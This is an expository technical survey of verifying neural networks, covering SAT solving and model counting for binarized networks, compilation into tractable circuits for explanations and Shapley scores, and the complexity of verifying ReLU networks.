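*Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory chip designed for this search. The chip lowers its own supply voltage to cause random errors in the stored numbers, which helps the search escape poor solutions. The final bits may still break some of the network's rules, but they include a proposed set of pixel flips, and running the network on the changed image shows whether the flips work. Vadlamani and colleagues project that the chip would converge 178 times faster than an ordinary processor and be 1,538 times more power-efficient. The chip can only find counterexamples, so if it finds none, the network may or may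 not be robust.

### The largest networks so far

Among these methods, Jia and Rinard's has given exact results for the largest networks. Their larger network has about 48,000 hidden neurons on MNIST and 62,000 on CIFAR-10, if each position of each convolutional filter is counted as a neuron. Kim and Luedtke's largest network has 1,100. Jia and Rinard verified their larger network for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

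The number of neurons only roughly predicts how hard a network is to verify. When Jia and Rinard trained their larger MNIST network without the penalty on thresholds, it had the same architecture and a similar share of zero weights, but their solver failed to settle 65% of the test images within an hour each. The records therefore apply to networks trained to be verifiable. The CIFAR-10 network that withstands changes of 8/255 classifies only 35% of unchanged photographs correctly. Yang and colleagues name binarized vision and language models as a future goal of certified verification.

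## Compiling a network into a circuit that can be counted and explained

A SAT solver only determines whether a counterexample exists, and a trained network usually has one. Yang and colleagues tested their solver on 960 robustness problems, and 835 had a counterexample. They find this unsurprising because training is a statistical process, and they warn that a yes-or-no answer may therefore be uninformative. The number of inputs that violate the requirement is often more useful.

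Model counting means finding how many assignments make a formula true. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta et al.) applies it to binarized networks. The paper points out that designers usually claim a system behaves well with high probability rather than always, and a count can test such a claim. If N of the 2ⁿ possible inputs break a requirement, a uniformly random input breaks it with probability N/2ⁿ.

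The table shows their estimates of the share of altered images that each of four networks misclassifies, averaged over up to 30 originals. The networks read digit images of 10 by 10 black or white pixels.

| Hidden neurons | Test accuracy | Up to 2 pixels flipped | Exactly 5 pixels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 22.3% |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 27.9% |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 24.0% |
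| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 38.7% |

The most accurate network has the highest average share of errors at five flips, but that average covers only the 13 images for which the count finished within 24 hours.

### Why counting is harder than satisfiability

Satisfiability is the standard problem of the complexity class NP, whose problems have solutions that are quick to check. The corresponding problem for the class PP is whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. This problem is at least as hard as satisfiability, because any satisfiability question can be turned into a majority question. To test whether a formula f is satisfiable, add a new variable z and ask whether f ∨ z is true on more than half of all assignments. It is true on every assignment with z = 1, which is half of them, so the answer is yes exactly when f ∨ z is also true on some assignment with z = 0,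 which requires f to be true.

Counting the inputs that make even a single neuron output 1 is at least as hard as number partitioning. Baluta and colleagues proved that, for binarized networks, this problem is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of any CNF formula.

One way to deal with this difficulty is to rewrite the network in a form that makes counting easy, which may take a long time. The other is to estimate the count.

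### Circuits that can be counted in one pass

A tractable circuit is one whose structure lets questions such as counting be answered in time polynomial in its size. Two properties make counting possible in circuits whose NOT gates appear only at the inputs:

- A circuit is **decomposable** if the parts feeding any AND gate have no variables in common.
- A circuit is **deterministic** if at most one input of any OR gate can be 1 at a time.

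The formula given earlier for the example neuron is not deterministic, because it contains A ∨ B, and A and B can both be 1. Replacing A ∨ B with A ∨ (¬A ∧ B) fixes this without changing the function, and gives a circuit of five gates. We count by giving each variable and negated variable the share ½, multiplying at AND gates and adding at OR gates.

| Gate | Definition | Share of inputs that make it 1 |
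|---|---|---|
| g₁ | ¬A ∧ B | ½ × ½ = ¼ |
| g₂ | A ∨ g₁ | ½ + ¼ = ¾ |
| g₃ | ¬C ∧ g₂ | ½ × ¾ = ⅜ |
| g₄ | C ∧ A ∧ B | ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛ |
| g₅ | g₃ ∨ g₄ | ⅜ + ⅛ = ½ |

Half of the eight inputs is four, which agrees with the truth table. Multiplying is correct at an AND gate because its parts depend on different variables and are therefore independent. Adding is correct at an OR gate because no input is counted twice. With the original A ∨ B, the sum at the second gate would be ½ + ½ = 1 instead of ¾, and the final count would be five instead of four.

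The same pass works if the inputs are independent but not equally likely to be 0 or 1. If A is 1 with probability 0.9, replacing its share with 0.9 gives a 0.7 probability that the neuron outputs 1. Setting a variable's share to 1 or 0 fixes its value. With A fixed at 1, the result is ¾, so three of the four inputs with A = 1 produce output 1.

Shi and colleagues use a kind of tractable circuit called a sentential decision diagram (SDD). It divides the variables into two groups and lists mutually exclusive cases for the first group, each with a condition on the second. For the example neuron, the groups could be {A, B} and {C}:

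- If A and B are both 1, the output is 1.
- If exactly one of them is 1, the output is ¬C.
- If neither is 1, the output is 0.

The shares again give ¼ × 1 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × 0 = ½. In a larger SDD, each case and each condition is itself an SDD over a smaller group of variables. An OBDD is an SDD in which every split tests a single variable. For some functions, SDDs are exponentially smaller than OBDDs.

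### Compiling from the bottom up

Each neuron can be compiled into its own tractable circuit, but connecting these circuits usually does not give a tractable circuit for the network. Two neurons in the same layer often read the same inputs, so an AND gate that combines their outputs is not decomposable.

Shi and colleagues therefore compile the connected circuit a second time. They start with a one-variable SDD for each network input. Then, at each gate in order, they combine the SDDs of its inputs into an SDD for its output. The SDD of the last gate represents the whole network. Negating an SDD takes time proportional to its size, and combining SDDs of sizes s and t with AND or OR takes time proportional to s·t.

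Each step is fast, but the growth in size can compound. If each of 20 steps doubles the size of the diagram, the result is about a million times larger than the starting diagram. The intermediate diagrams can also be far larger than the final one, so compilation may run out of memory even when the network computes a simple function.

In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) compiled fully connected binarized networks into decision diagrams that cover every possible input, with a time limit of eight hours.

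| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Diagram nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 288 | almost none |
| 16 | 32 | 18,864 | 0.8 s |
| 16 | 64, 32 | 17,636 | 28 s |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 152,830,875 | 3 hours |
| 64 | 10 | not finished | more than 8 hours |

The last network has only ten hidden neurons, but each of them reads all 64 inputs.

### A network that tells zeros from ones

The digit classifiers of Shi and colleagues have 256 inputs, four times as many, and could still be compiled exactly, probably because each neuron takes at most nine inputs. A 3 by 3 filter moves over the 16 by 16 image in steps of two pixels and produces a 7 by 7 grid. A 2 by 2 filter, also in steps of two, reduces this to a 3 by 3 grid, and one output neuron combines the nine results. Each network therefore has 49 + 9 + 1 = 59 neurons. Shi and colleagues trained the networks with sigmoid activations and then replaced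 these with step activations.

The network for telling zeros from ones classified 98.74% of the test images correctly. Its SDD has 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges, and represents the network's answer on all 2²⁵⁶ possible images.

#### Explanations that guarantee the answer

An SDD can be used to find which parts of an image were enough to produce the network's answer. A prime-implicant explanation is a set of input values that guarantees the answer whatever the other inputs are, but no longer does so if any value is removed from the set.

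For the example neuron and the input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the literals A, B and ¬C are all true, and any two of them are enough to make the output 1. The explanations are therefore {A = 1, B = 1}, {A = 1, C = 0} and {B = 1, C = 0}. If C is 1 instead, the only explanation is {A = 1, B = 1}.

Darwiche combines all such explanations into one formula, the complete reason for a decision. It is the most general condition that guarantees the decision and uses only values from the given input, joined by AND and OR. For A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the complete reason is

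(A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬C) ∨ (B ∧ ¬C)

Written as an AND of ORs, the same formula shows how to change the decision:

(A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ ¬C) ∧ (B ∨ ¬C)

Making any one of the three clauses false takes two flips, which matches the distance of 2 found earlier for this input. When C is 1, the complete reason is just A ∧ B. One can compute the complete reason from a suitable representation, such as an OBDD, in time proportional to the representation's size.

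Shi and colleagues found that the shortest explanation for one image of a zero is three white pixels. The network classifies every image with those three pixels white as a zero, whatever the values of the other 253 pixels. Such images make up one eighth of all possible images. For an image of a one, the shortest explanation consists of patches of black pixels on the left and right and two white pixels in the centre.

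The explanations can also be used to fool the network. Shi and colleagues kept the three white pixels and filled in the rest of the image so that it looked like a one. The network still classified it as a zero, because those three pixels are enough to guarantee that output. In the same way, they made an image that the network wrongly classified as a one, and they obtained similar results for other pairs of digits. The network had learned which pixels separate the two classes in its training images, which it could do without recognising the shape of a digit.

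Other explanation methods look for values that make the answer highly likely under some distribution of images. A prime-implicant explanation guarantees the answer without exception, but the guarantee has to hold even for images that look like random noise. It also doesn't establish whether people find such explanations understandable.

#### Monotone and unused inputs

A circuit can also show how each input affects the output in general. Here, an input is monotone if raising it either never lowers the output or never raises it. It is unused if changing it never affects the output. Both checks compare two versions of the function, one with the input set to 0 and the other with it set to 1. The input is unused if the two versions are equal, and monotone if one implies the other.

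A single neuron's output is monotone in each input, and the sign of the input's weight gives the direction. An input with a nonzero weight can still be unused. For example, the neuron 2x + 2y + z ≥ 2 outputs 1 exactly when x or y is 1, so z makes no difference. Deciding whether an input is unused is NP-hard in general, but with an SDD it takes time proportional to the diagram's size.

In the zero-versus-one network, most pixels are monotone, which suggests that its behaviour is fairly simple. The network does not use some pixels along the right and bottom edges because the filters do not reach them. Shi and colleagues also found a block of unused pixels near the middle of the image. Only one neuron in the second layer depends on them, and the network's output does not depend on that neuron.

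### Average robustness

An input's robustness is the smallest number of bit flips that changes the output. In an OBDD, this is the length of the shortest path from the root to the opposite output, counting 0 for each edge that matches the input and 1 for each edge that doesn't. For a network without a tractable circuit, deciding whether an input's robustness is at least k is coNP-complete, so a SAT solver is the natural tool.

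Shi and colleagues also define the robustness of a whole network as the average robustness of all 2ⁿ inputs. Computing this average involves counting. If f is any CNF formula and z is a new variable, every input that satisfies f ∧ z has robustness 1, because setting z to 0 changes the result. Adding up the robustness of these inputs therefore gives the number of solutions of f.

Their algorithm begins with the inputs that produce output 1:

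1. Let h₁ be the network's function f.
2. For k = 2, 3, and so on, let hₖ be true on an input if hₖ₋₁ is true on it and on every input that differs from it in one position.
3. Stop when hₖ is false everywhere.

An input satisfies hₖ exactly when its output is 1 and changing that output takes at least k flips. The inputs with output 1 and robustness exactly k are therefore those that satisfy hₖ but not hₖ₊₁. The algorithm counts these inputs for each k, multiplies each count by k and adds up the results. Running it again on ¬f covers the inputs with output 0. Dividing the combined total by 2ⁿ gives the average robustness.

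For the example neuron, four inputs satisfy h₁. Only A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 satisfies h₂, and none satisfies h₃. Three inputs therefore have robustness 1 and one has robustness 2, for a total of 5. The robustness values of the inputs with output 0 also add up to 5, so the average over all eight inputs is 10/8 = 1.25.

Each operation in the algorithm is fast on its own when the diagram is an SDD. But each round combines two versions of the diagram for every input, or 512 versions for a 256-pixel image, and a sequence of combinations that long can take exponential time.

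Shi and colleagues used the algorithm to compare two networks trained to tell ones from twos. The networks had the same architecture and training data but started from different random weights.

| | Net 1 | Net 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness, all images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

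The networks differ in accuracy by only 1.25 percentage points, but Net 1 is more than three times as robust on average over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. Almost none of these images resemble a digit, so the average mostly reflects images that look like noise. On real test images, the gap is smaller and both networks are less robust than their overall averages. For some test images, flipping a single pixel changes Net 2's answer.

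### Shapley scores

A Shapley score is a number that measures how much an input's value contributed to the output, whereas a prime-implicant explanation only includes the input or leaves it out. The score comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide a team's winnings among its players.

Let G(s) be the average output when the inputs in a set s keep their actual values and all others are random. For an input F among n inputs, the score is

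Σ [ |s|! (n − |s| − 1)! / n! ] · [ G(s ∪ {F}) − G(s) ]

where the sum runs over all sets s that do not contain F. This is the average change in G when F is fixed, if the inputs are fixed one at a time in random order.

For the example neuron with A = B = C = 1 and uniformly random inputs, G takes these values:

| Fixed inputs | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
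| G | ½ | ¾ | ¾ | ¼ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The scores are ⅓ for A, ⅓ for B and −⅙ for C. The negative score means that C = 1 worked against the output of 1. The scores add up to ½, the difference between the actual output and the average output.

With n inputs, the sum has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, and each term needs two averages over the inputs that are not fixed. Computing the scores is as hard as model counting for several kinds of classifiers, but takes only polynomial time for deterministic and decomposable circuits. The algorithm groups the sets s by size. For each gate and each size, it uses the totals of the gate's inputs to compute one total over all sets of that size, so it never has to list the sets. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* that the scores can therefore be computed for any binary network that can be compiled into such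 a circuit, although the compilation can take a lot of computation.

Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, did this by converting the network to a CNF formula, the formula to an SDD, and the SDD to a circuit of the required form. They avoid the extra variables that keep formulas short for a SAT solver, because a circuit with those variables could not be used to compute the scores, and removing them afterwards could make the circuit non-deterministic.

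The worked example has three inputs and three hidden neurons, and its formula simplifies to "at most one input is true". One hidden neuron tests whether at least two inputs are true, and another tests whether at most one is. These two neurons always give opposite outputs, and the output neuron gives them opposite weights, so their contributions add up and outweigh the third hidden neuron's.

Bertossi and León trained a network with 13 hidden neurons to predict whether a block of houses in California has a high value, based on 13 yes-or-no features. In a shorter paper, *Compiling Neural Network Classifiers into Boolean Circuits for Efficient Shap-Score Computation* (2023), they computed Shap scores for up to 100 blocks, both with the circuit algorithm and directly from the network's inputs and outputs. The scores agreed, and the circuit algorithm was far faster. But converting the network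 to CNF took 1.3 hours, even though a function of 13 inputs has a truth table of only 8,192 rows. They call their conversion method rather naive and see considerable room for improvement. The experiment shows that the scores can be computed quickly once a circuit exists, but not that the method works for larger networks.

### Decision diagrams for a limited region

A diagram can be much smaller if it only has to match the network near one image. One method learns such a diagram using two kinds of queries. A membership query runs the network on a particular input to get its output. An equivalence query uses a SAT solver to check whether the current diagram agrees with the network everywhere in the region around the image. If the solver finds a difference, the method corrects the diagram and checks again.

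Zhang and colleagues report that this method needs n equivalence queries and 6n² + n·log m membership queries to build a diagram with n nodes and m variables. A diagram with 1,000 nodes would need 1,000 equivalence queries and about six million membership queries. On a network with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons, the method took 403 seconds to cover all images that differ from a given one in at most six pixels.

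Zhang and colleagues build the diagram directly from the neurons instead. A binarized neuron with n inputs and threshold k needs only about k(n − k) nodes. Their tool combines the neurons' diagrams layer by layer, considering only the combinations of values that the previous layer can produce from images in the region. It produces one diagram for each class, containing the images in the region that the network assigns to that class. For a network with ten hidden neurons instead of five, and the same number of inputs and flips, this took about three seconds.

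Layer width matters more than the number of inputs. One network had 784 inputs and 180 hidden neurons in layers of 30 to 50. At six flips, its region contains about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ images, and the diagrams took 238 seconds on average. Another network had only 100 inputs but a hidden layer of 100 neurons, and the tool ran out of memory on all ten test images at six flips.

Separate diagrams make it possible to find which mistakes a network makes, as well as how many. For images within two pixel flips of a particular image of a 1, the 784-input network's only wrong answer was 2. Near a particular image of a 5, its only wrong answer was 3. Zhang and colleagues also computed essential features, the pixel values shared by all images in the region that the network assigns to a given class. These values are necessary for the network to give that answer, whereas those in a prime-implicant explanation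 are sufficient.

### Estimating a count with random constraints

Approximate counting avoids building a diagram. It uses random XOR constraints, each of which requires that an odd number, or an even number, of randomly chosen variables be 1. About half of a formula's solutions satisfy such a constraint, so each added constraint roughly halves the number that remain. The method works as follows:

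1. Add random XOR constraints until only a few solutions remain.
2. Use a SAT solver to list the remaining solutions.
3. If there are n of them after m constraints, estimate the total as n·2ᵐ.

For example, if 37 solutions remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is 37 × 2²⁰, or about 39 million. Repeating the procedure with new constraints and taking the median makes a bad estimate less likely.

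Baluta and colleagues used settings that give the estimate at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. Testing random inputs cannot give such a guarantee for rare events. If one input in a trillion breaks a requirement, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it, but a SAT solver can search for it directly.

The count must be of distinct network inputs. Some encodings leave the extra variables partly free, so one input can correspond to several solutions of the formula. Baluta and colleagues therefore count solutions as different only if their inputs differ, and they proved that their encoding gives the correct count under this rule.

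Their tool, NPAQ, produced estimates for 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each. The formulas came from 84 networks with up to 51,410 parameters. Many of the robustness questions did not need the method, because even at five flips there are only about 75 million images to check. It was indispensable for two other applications:

- **Hidden triggers:** An attacker can train a network to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the image. In one network, this worked on 77.70% of test images with the pattern, but on only about 0.19% of all 2⁹⁶ possible images with it.
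- **Fairness:** For a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, NPAQ estimated how often changing only the recorded gender raises the prediction above that line. It does so for about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ combinations of the other features.

As with average robustness, these counts give every combination of inputs the same weight, including combinations that would never occur in practice.

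Zhang and colleagues used their exact diagrams to check NPAQ's estimates. Of the 115 robustness problems that both tools solved, 89 estimates (77%) were within the guaranteed factor of 1.8. This is slightly below the guaranteed 80%, but the shortfall is small enough to be due to chance. On one network, NPAQ's estimates for up to two flips averaged 875 misclassified images, while the exact counts averaged 1,806.

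Errors of this size matter when comparing networks. Baluta and colleagues retrained their networks on adversarial examples and found that the original network was more robust than the retrained one in 11 of 16 comparisons. Some of the differences, such as 561 misclassified images against 615, are too small for the guarantee to confirm.

### Certified counts

An approximate count also depends on the solver being correct. It is easy to check the solutions the solver lists, but the estimate is only right if the list is complete. Yang and colleagues extended their certified solver to cover this. Their counter records the number of XOR constraints and the solutions found. A separate checker verifies each solution and then requires a proof that no others remain. The solver produces this as an ordinary proof of unsatisfiability.

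They tested the counter on all 960 robustness problems, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. They compared it with an earlier certified counter that represents each neuron with clauses instead of a single constraint.

| Counter | Counts completed | Counts certified |
|---|---|---|
| On clauses | 663 | 41 (4%) |
| On neurons | 832 | 827 (86%) |

The baseline often found a count but could not certify it in time. Its record of each solution must include the values of all the extra variables in the clauses, which makes the files very large. On the problems both could certify, the new counter was 218 times faster.

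Certification shows that the counter carried out its procedure correctly, but the result is still an estimate, guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80%. Without certificates, the new counter completed 868 of the 960 counts, while Ganak, an exact counter that works on clauses, completed 424.

### Network size and the questions answered

More informative answers are currently available only for smaller networks. The table compares the largest networks in the studies described so far.

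| Method | Largest network | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solving (Jia and Rinard) | about 62,000 hidden neurons | Whether a counterexample exists near an image |
| Approximate counting (Baluta and colleagues) | 400 hidden neurons | Roughly how many inputs break a requirement |
| Decision diagrams (Zhang and colleagues) | 200 hidden neurons | Exact counts and explanations within a few flips of an image |
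| SDDs (Shi and colleagues) | 59 neurons | Exact counts, average robustness and explanations over all inputs |

The networks differ in structure and training, so the figures give only a rough idea of what each method can handle. The order is what we would expect from complexity theory, since a method that can count satisfying assignments can also decide satisfiability.

A SAT solver or an approximate counter starts a new search for every question, whereas compilation does most of the computation once, and each later question about the same network may then take only a single pass through the circuit. Compilation is therefore most useful when the network is small and many of its individual decisions need explaining.

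## Real-valued inputs and activations

Many networks take measurements such as speeds and distances as inputs instead of bits, and most use ReLU or another real-valued activation. The table summarises the different effects of these two departures from the Boolean setting.

| Inputs | Activation | Exact description of the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | Step | Boolean formula over the inputs |
| Real | Step | Boolean formula over the first layer's outputs, plus linear inequalities |
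| 0/1 | ReLU | Boolean formula over the inputs, but from a much larger circuit |
| Real | ReLU | One bit for each neuron, plus linear inequalities |

### Real inputs with step activations

A Boolean formula that uses finitely many binary digits of a real input cannot always compute a step activation exactly. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when x ≥ 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary, and 0 otherwise. However many digits the formula uses, some inputs just below 1/3 and some just above it share all of those digits, so the formula gives the same answer for both and is wrong on one side.

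The Boolean encoding works better if it starts at the first layer's outputs instead of the network's inputs. A first-layer neuron with a step activation outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b ≥ 0. The boundary where its output changes is a line for two inputs and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line, for more. Every later neuron receives only bits, so the rest of the network is a Boolean function of the first layer's outputs, and the encodings for 0/1 inputs apply to it unchanged.

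The Boolean part does not encode which first-layer outputs can occur together. For example, a network might have one real input x and two first-layer neurons, where h₁ is 1 when x ≥ 1 and h₂ is 1 when x ≥ 2. If the network's output is h₂ ∧ ¬h₁, a SAT solver will find that h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 makes the output 1. But no number is at least 2 and less than 1, so the network always outputs 0. Adding the clause h₁ ∨ ¬h₂ removes this false counterexample.

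A solver can find such clauses as it needs them:

1. Use a SAT solver to find first-layer outputs that violate the requirement.
2. Use linear programming to look for a real input that produces them.
3. If there is one, it is a genuine counterexample.
4. If there is none, find a small set of inequalities that contradict each other, add a clause that forbids this combination, and start again.

Programs that combine a SAT solver with a solver for another kind of mathematics in this way are called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers.

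The number of possible patterns depends on the number of inputs. With d real inputs, N first-layer neurons can produce at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

different patterns, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons from N. For 100 neurons and two inputs, that is 5,051 patterns out of 2¹⁰⁰. If d is fixed, the number grows only polynomially with N, and one can list all the patterns and run the rest of the network on each. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the bound is 2ᴺ and excludes nothing.

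### A patch of one colour

The uniform-occlusion theorem of Goyal and Dutta concerns the case d = 1, where a patch of a single colour c covers part of the image and c is the only unknown. As c increases, each first-layer neuron switches at most once, at a value called its breakpoint. Later layers add no breakpoints because their inputs stay constant between consecutive breakpoints.

Goyal and Dutta illustrate this with an image of six pixels, four of them covered. The two first-layer sums are 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, so the breakpoints are c = −1 and c = −1.5. Two more layers with sign activations follow, and then scores for four classes. The values in the table here are calculated from the weights printed in the paper. The paper's own table contains arithmetic errors.

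| Colour | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Class scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c < −1.5 | −1, −1 | −1, 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, −2, 2, 0 | Class 3 |
| −1.5 ≤ c < −1 | −1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0, 0, −2 | Class 1 |
| c ≥ −1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0, −2, 2, 0 | Class 3 |

The network assigns the original image to class 3. Values of c between −1.5 and −1 change this answer, but testing only a very low and a very high value would suggest that the patch never matters. If colours have to be between 0 and 255, the network is robust to this patch, because the last row covers all of these values.

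Goyal and Dutta test each breakpoint and one value below the lowest, which is enough here because both sums increase with c. But a neuron with the sum 5 − c still outputs +1 at its breakpoint of 5 and changes only above it, so one should also test a value in every gap. Their formula for the running time multiplies the widths of all the layers, which would make the running time exponential in the depth. For ten layers of 100 neurons, the formula gives 10²⁰ operations, but one run of the network takes only about 90,000 multiplications, so the algorithm is polynomial, as they claim.

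For a 28 by 28 image, a 5 by 5 patch has 576 positions. With 200 first-layer neurons, checking them all takes at most 576 × 401 = 230,976 runs of the network. A patch with two colours has two real unknowns and at most 20,101 patterns per position, which is still manageable. If every pixel in the patch can have its own colour, the number of unknowns grows with the patch and the bound is no longer polynomial. Goyal and Dutta proved this version of the problem NP-complete.

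### 0/1 inputs with ReLU

A network that takes bits as input and outputs a yes-or-no decision computes a Boolean function whatever its activations are, because it has only finitely many possible inputs. With real-valued activations, however, the signals inside the network can carry magnitudes.

With a ReLU, the example neuron of Shi and colleagues outputs 0.43, 0.63, 0.53 or 1.58 on the four inputs for which the step version outputs 1. Suppose the next neuron has a step activation and outputs 1 when this value is at least 0.6. It then outputs 1 for 0.63 and 1.58, the values for the two inputs with A = 1 and C = 0, so the two neurons together compute A ∧ ¬C. A neuron that received only the step version's output could not separate these two inputs from the other two.

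A circuit that reproduces such a network exactly has to carry every bit of every signal. In a network with 256 ReLU neurons per layer, no biases, and integer weights from −255 to 255 (eight bits plus a sign), each layer can multiply the largest possible value by 256 × 255 = 65,280. The table shows how many bits an exact sum may need.

| Layers | Largest possible sum | Bits, including the sign |
|---|---|---|
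| 1 | 65,280 | 17 |
| 2 | about 4.3 × 10⁹ | 33 |
| 5 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 81 |
| 10 | about 1.4 × 10⁴⁸ | 161 |

With a step activation, each neuron also computes a 17-bit sum but outputs only one bit, so the sums in the tenth layer have no more bits than those in the first.

By a rough count, a step network with ten such layers needs about 13 million gates, and the ReLU network needs about 950 million. The count assumes that half of the eight digits in a typical weight are 1, so multiplying by that weight means adding four shifted copies of the input, at about five gates per bit. The ReLU network needs more gates because an input to its tenth layer can have 144 bits instead of one.

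A network with L layers of n neurons and b-bit weights has sums of about L(b + log₂ n) bits, and its circuit has on the order of n²L²b(b + log₂ n) gates. An exact Boolean encoding of polynomial size therefore always exists, but it can still be too large to use. The clauses for adder circuits also propagate poorly, so the SAT solver has to search more. Hardware avoids the growth in bit width by rounding every result to a fixed number of bits, but rounding changes the function the network computes.

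The opposite translation, from Boolean circuits to ReLU networks, is easy. For 0/1 values, x AND y is max(0, x + y − 1), and NOT x is 1 − x. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) extends this idea to essentially any kind of circuit by replacing each gate with a small ReLU network. The resulting network has roughly as many neurons as the circuit has gates. Verifying ReLU networks on 0/1 inputs is therefore at least as hard as satisfiability.

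### Real inputs with ReLU

When the inputs are real and the activations are ReLUs, there is no finite Boolean formula over the inputs, for the same reason as with step activations, and there is no layer after which all the signals are bits. But a ReLU has only two modes. If its sum is at least 0, it is active and passes the sum on; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. The activation pattern lists every neuron's mode as a bit. Once the pattern is fixed, every neuron is a linear function of the inputs, and so is the whole network.

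Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, use a small network that shows how this works. It has one input x between 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons and an output y:

r₁ = max(0, 2x), r₂ = max(0, 2x − 1), y = r₁ − 2r₂

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. We can prove that it never reaches 1.2 by checking the four activation patterns.

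| r₁ | r₂ | Inputs with this pattern | Output | Needed for y ≥ 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | none (x < 0) | 0 | impossible |
| inactive | active | none (x < 0 and x ≥ ½) | 2 − 4x | x ≤ 0.2 |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x < ½ | 2x | x ≥ 0.6 |
| active | active | ½ ≤ x ≤ 1 | 2 − 2x | x ≤ 0.4 |

The conditions in every row contradict each other, so no input gives an output of 1.2 or more. In a larger network, each row becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. But checking every row is difficult because a network with N neurons can have 2ᴺ of them.

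Many of these patterns can occur even with a single input. If we feed y into a second copy of the same network, the graph of the final output has four straight pieces instead of two. With s copies, it has 2ˢ pieces, so twenty copies, with 40 ReLU neurons in total, produce 1,048,576 pieces. With step activations, 40 neurons reading one real input can produce at most 41 patterns, and deeper layers cannot add any. The method for uniform occlusion does not carry over to ReLU networks because every layer can create new breakpoints.

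### Why ReLU verification is NP-complete

The verification problem for ReLU networks is to decide whether some input that satisfies one set of linear constraints produces an output that satisfies another. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) stated that this problem is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in the proof.

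A problem in NP needs a short certificate for every "yes" answer. The obvious certificate is the input itself, but for real inputs it is not clear in advance that a suitable one can be written with few digits. The proof uses the activation pattern instead, which has one bit per neuron. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, summarise the argument in four steps:

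1. Guess an activation pattern.
2. Replace each active ReLU by its sum and each inactive one by 0.
3. Combine the resulting linear network with the constraints on inputs and outputs, and require every neuron's sum to have the sign that the pattern gives it.
4. Solve this linear program.

We can show that the problem is also NP-hard by turning a CNF formula into a ReLU network. For a clause with literals ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃, the neuron max(0, 1 − ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ − ℓ₃) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. If the network's output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of these neurons' outputs, then y₁ ≥ 1 exactly when every clause is true.

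This works for 0/1 inputs, but real inputs need an extra condition. The formula

(p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ ¬q) ∧ (¬p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q)

is unsatisfiable, yet p = q = ½ makes all four clause neurons output 0, so y₁ is 1. To rule out such inputs, one can add two neurons for each variable x and compute

max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If y₂ is the sum of these expressions, then y₂ ≤ 0 only when every variable is 0 or 1. The false solution p = q = ½ gives y₂ = 1, so this condition excludes it.

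Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete for the same reason as verifying binarized networks, which is that a formula's variables can be inputs to the network. Real inputs and magnitudes do not put the problem in a harder class, because the activation pattern can be written as bits, and once it is chosen, only an easy calculation remains.

### Branch and bound

The leading verifiers for ReLU networks avoid checking every activation pattern by calculating bounds on each neuron's sum. If the sum has the same sign for every allowed input, the neuron is either always active or always inactive and needs no case distinction. Only the remaining neurons, called unstable, make the problem hard.

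For an unstable neuron, the verifier replaces the ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below. In the small network above, r₁ is always 2x, but r₂ is unstable because 2x − 1 ranges from −1 to 1. Any line of the form α(2x − 1) with α between 0 and 1 stays at or below r₂, so

y ≤ 2x − 2α(2x − 1)

With α = 0 or α = 1, this only shows that y is at most 2. With α = ½, the right side is exactly 1 for every x, which proves that y never reaches 1.2. Because the bound depends on the slope, verifiers adjust the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights.

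If the best bound is still too weak, the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into one case where a chosen unstable neuron is active and one where it is inactive. Each case has tighter bounds, which may settle that case or make other neurons stable. With enough time and exact arithmetic, branch and bound always finds the answer for a ReLU network, since splitting on every neuron leaves only linear programs. The verifier usually runs a separate search for counterexamples first.

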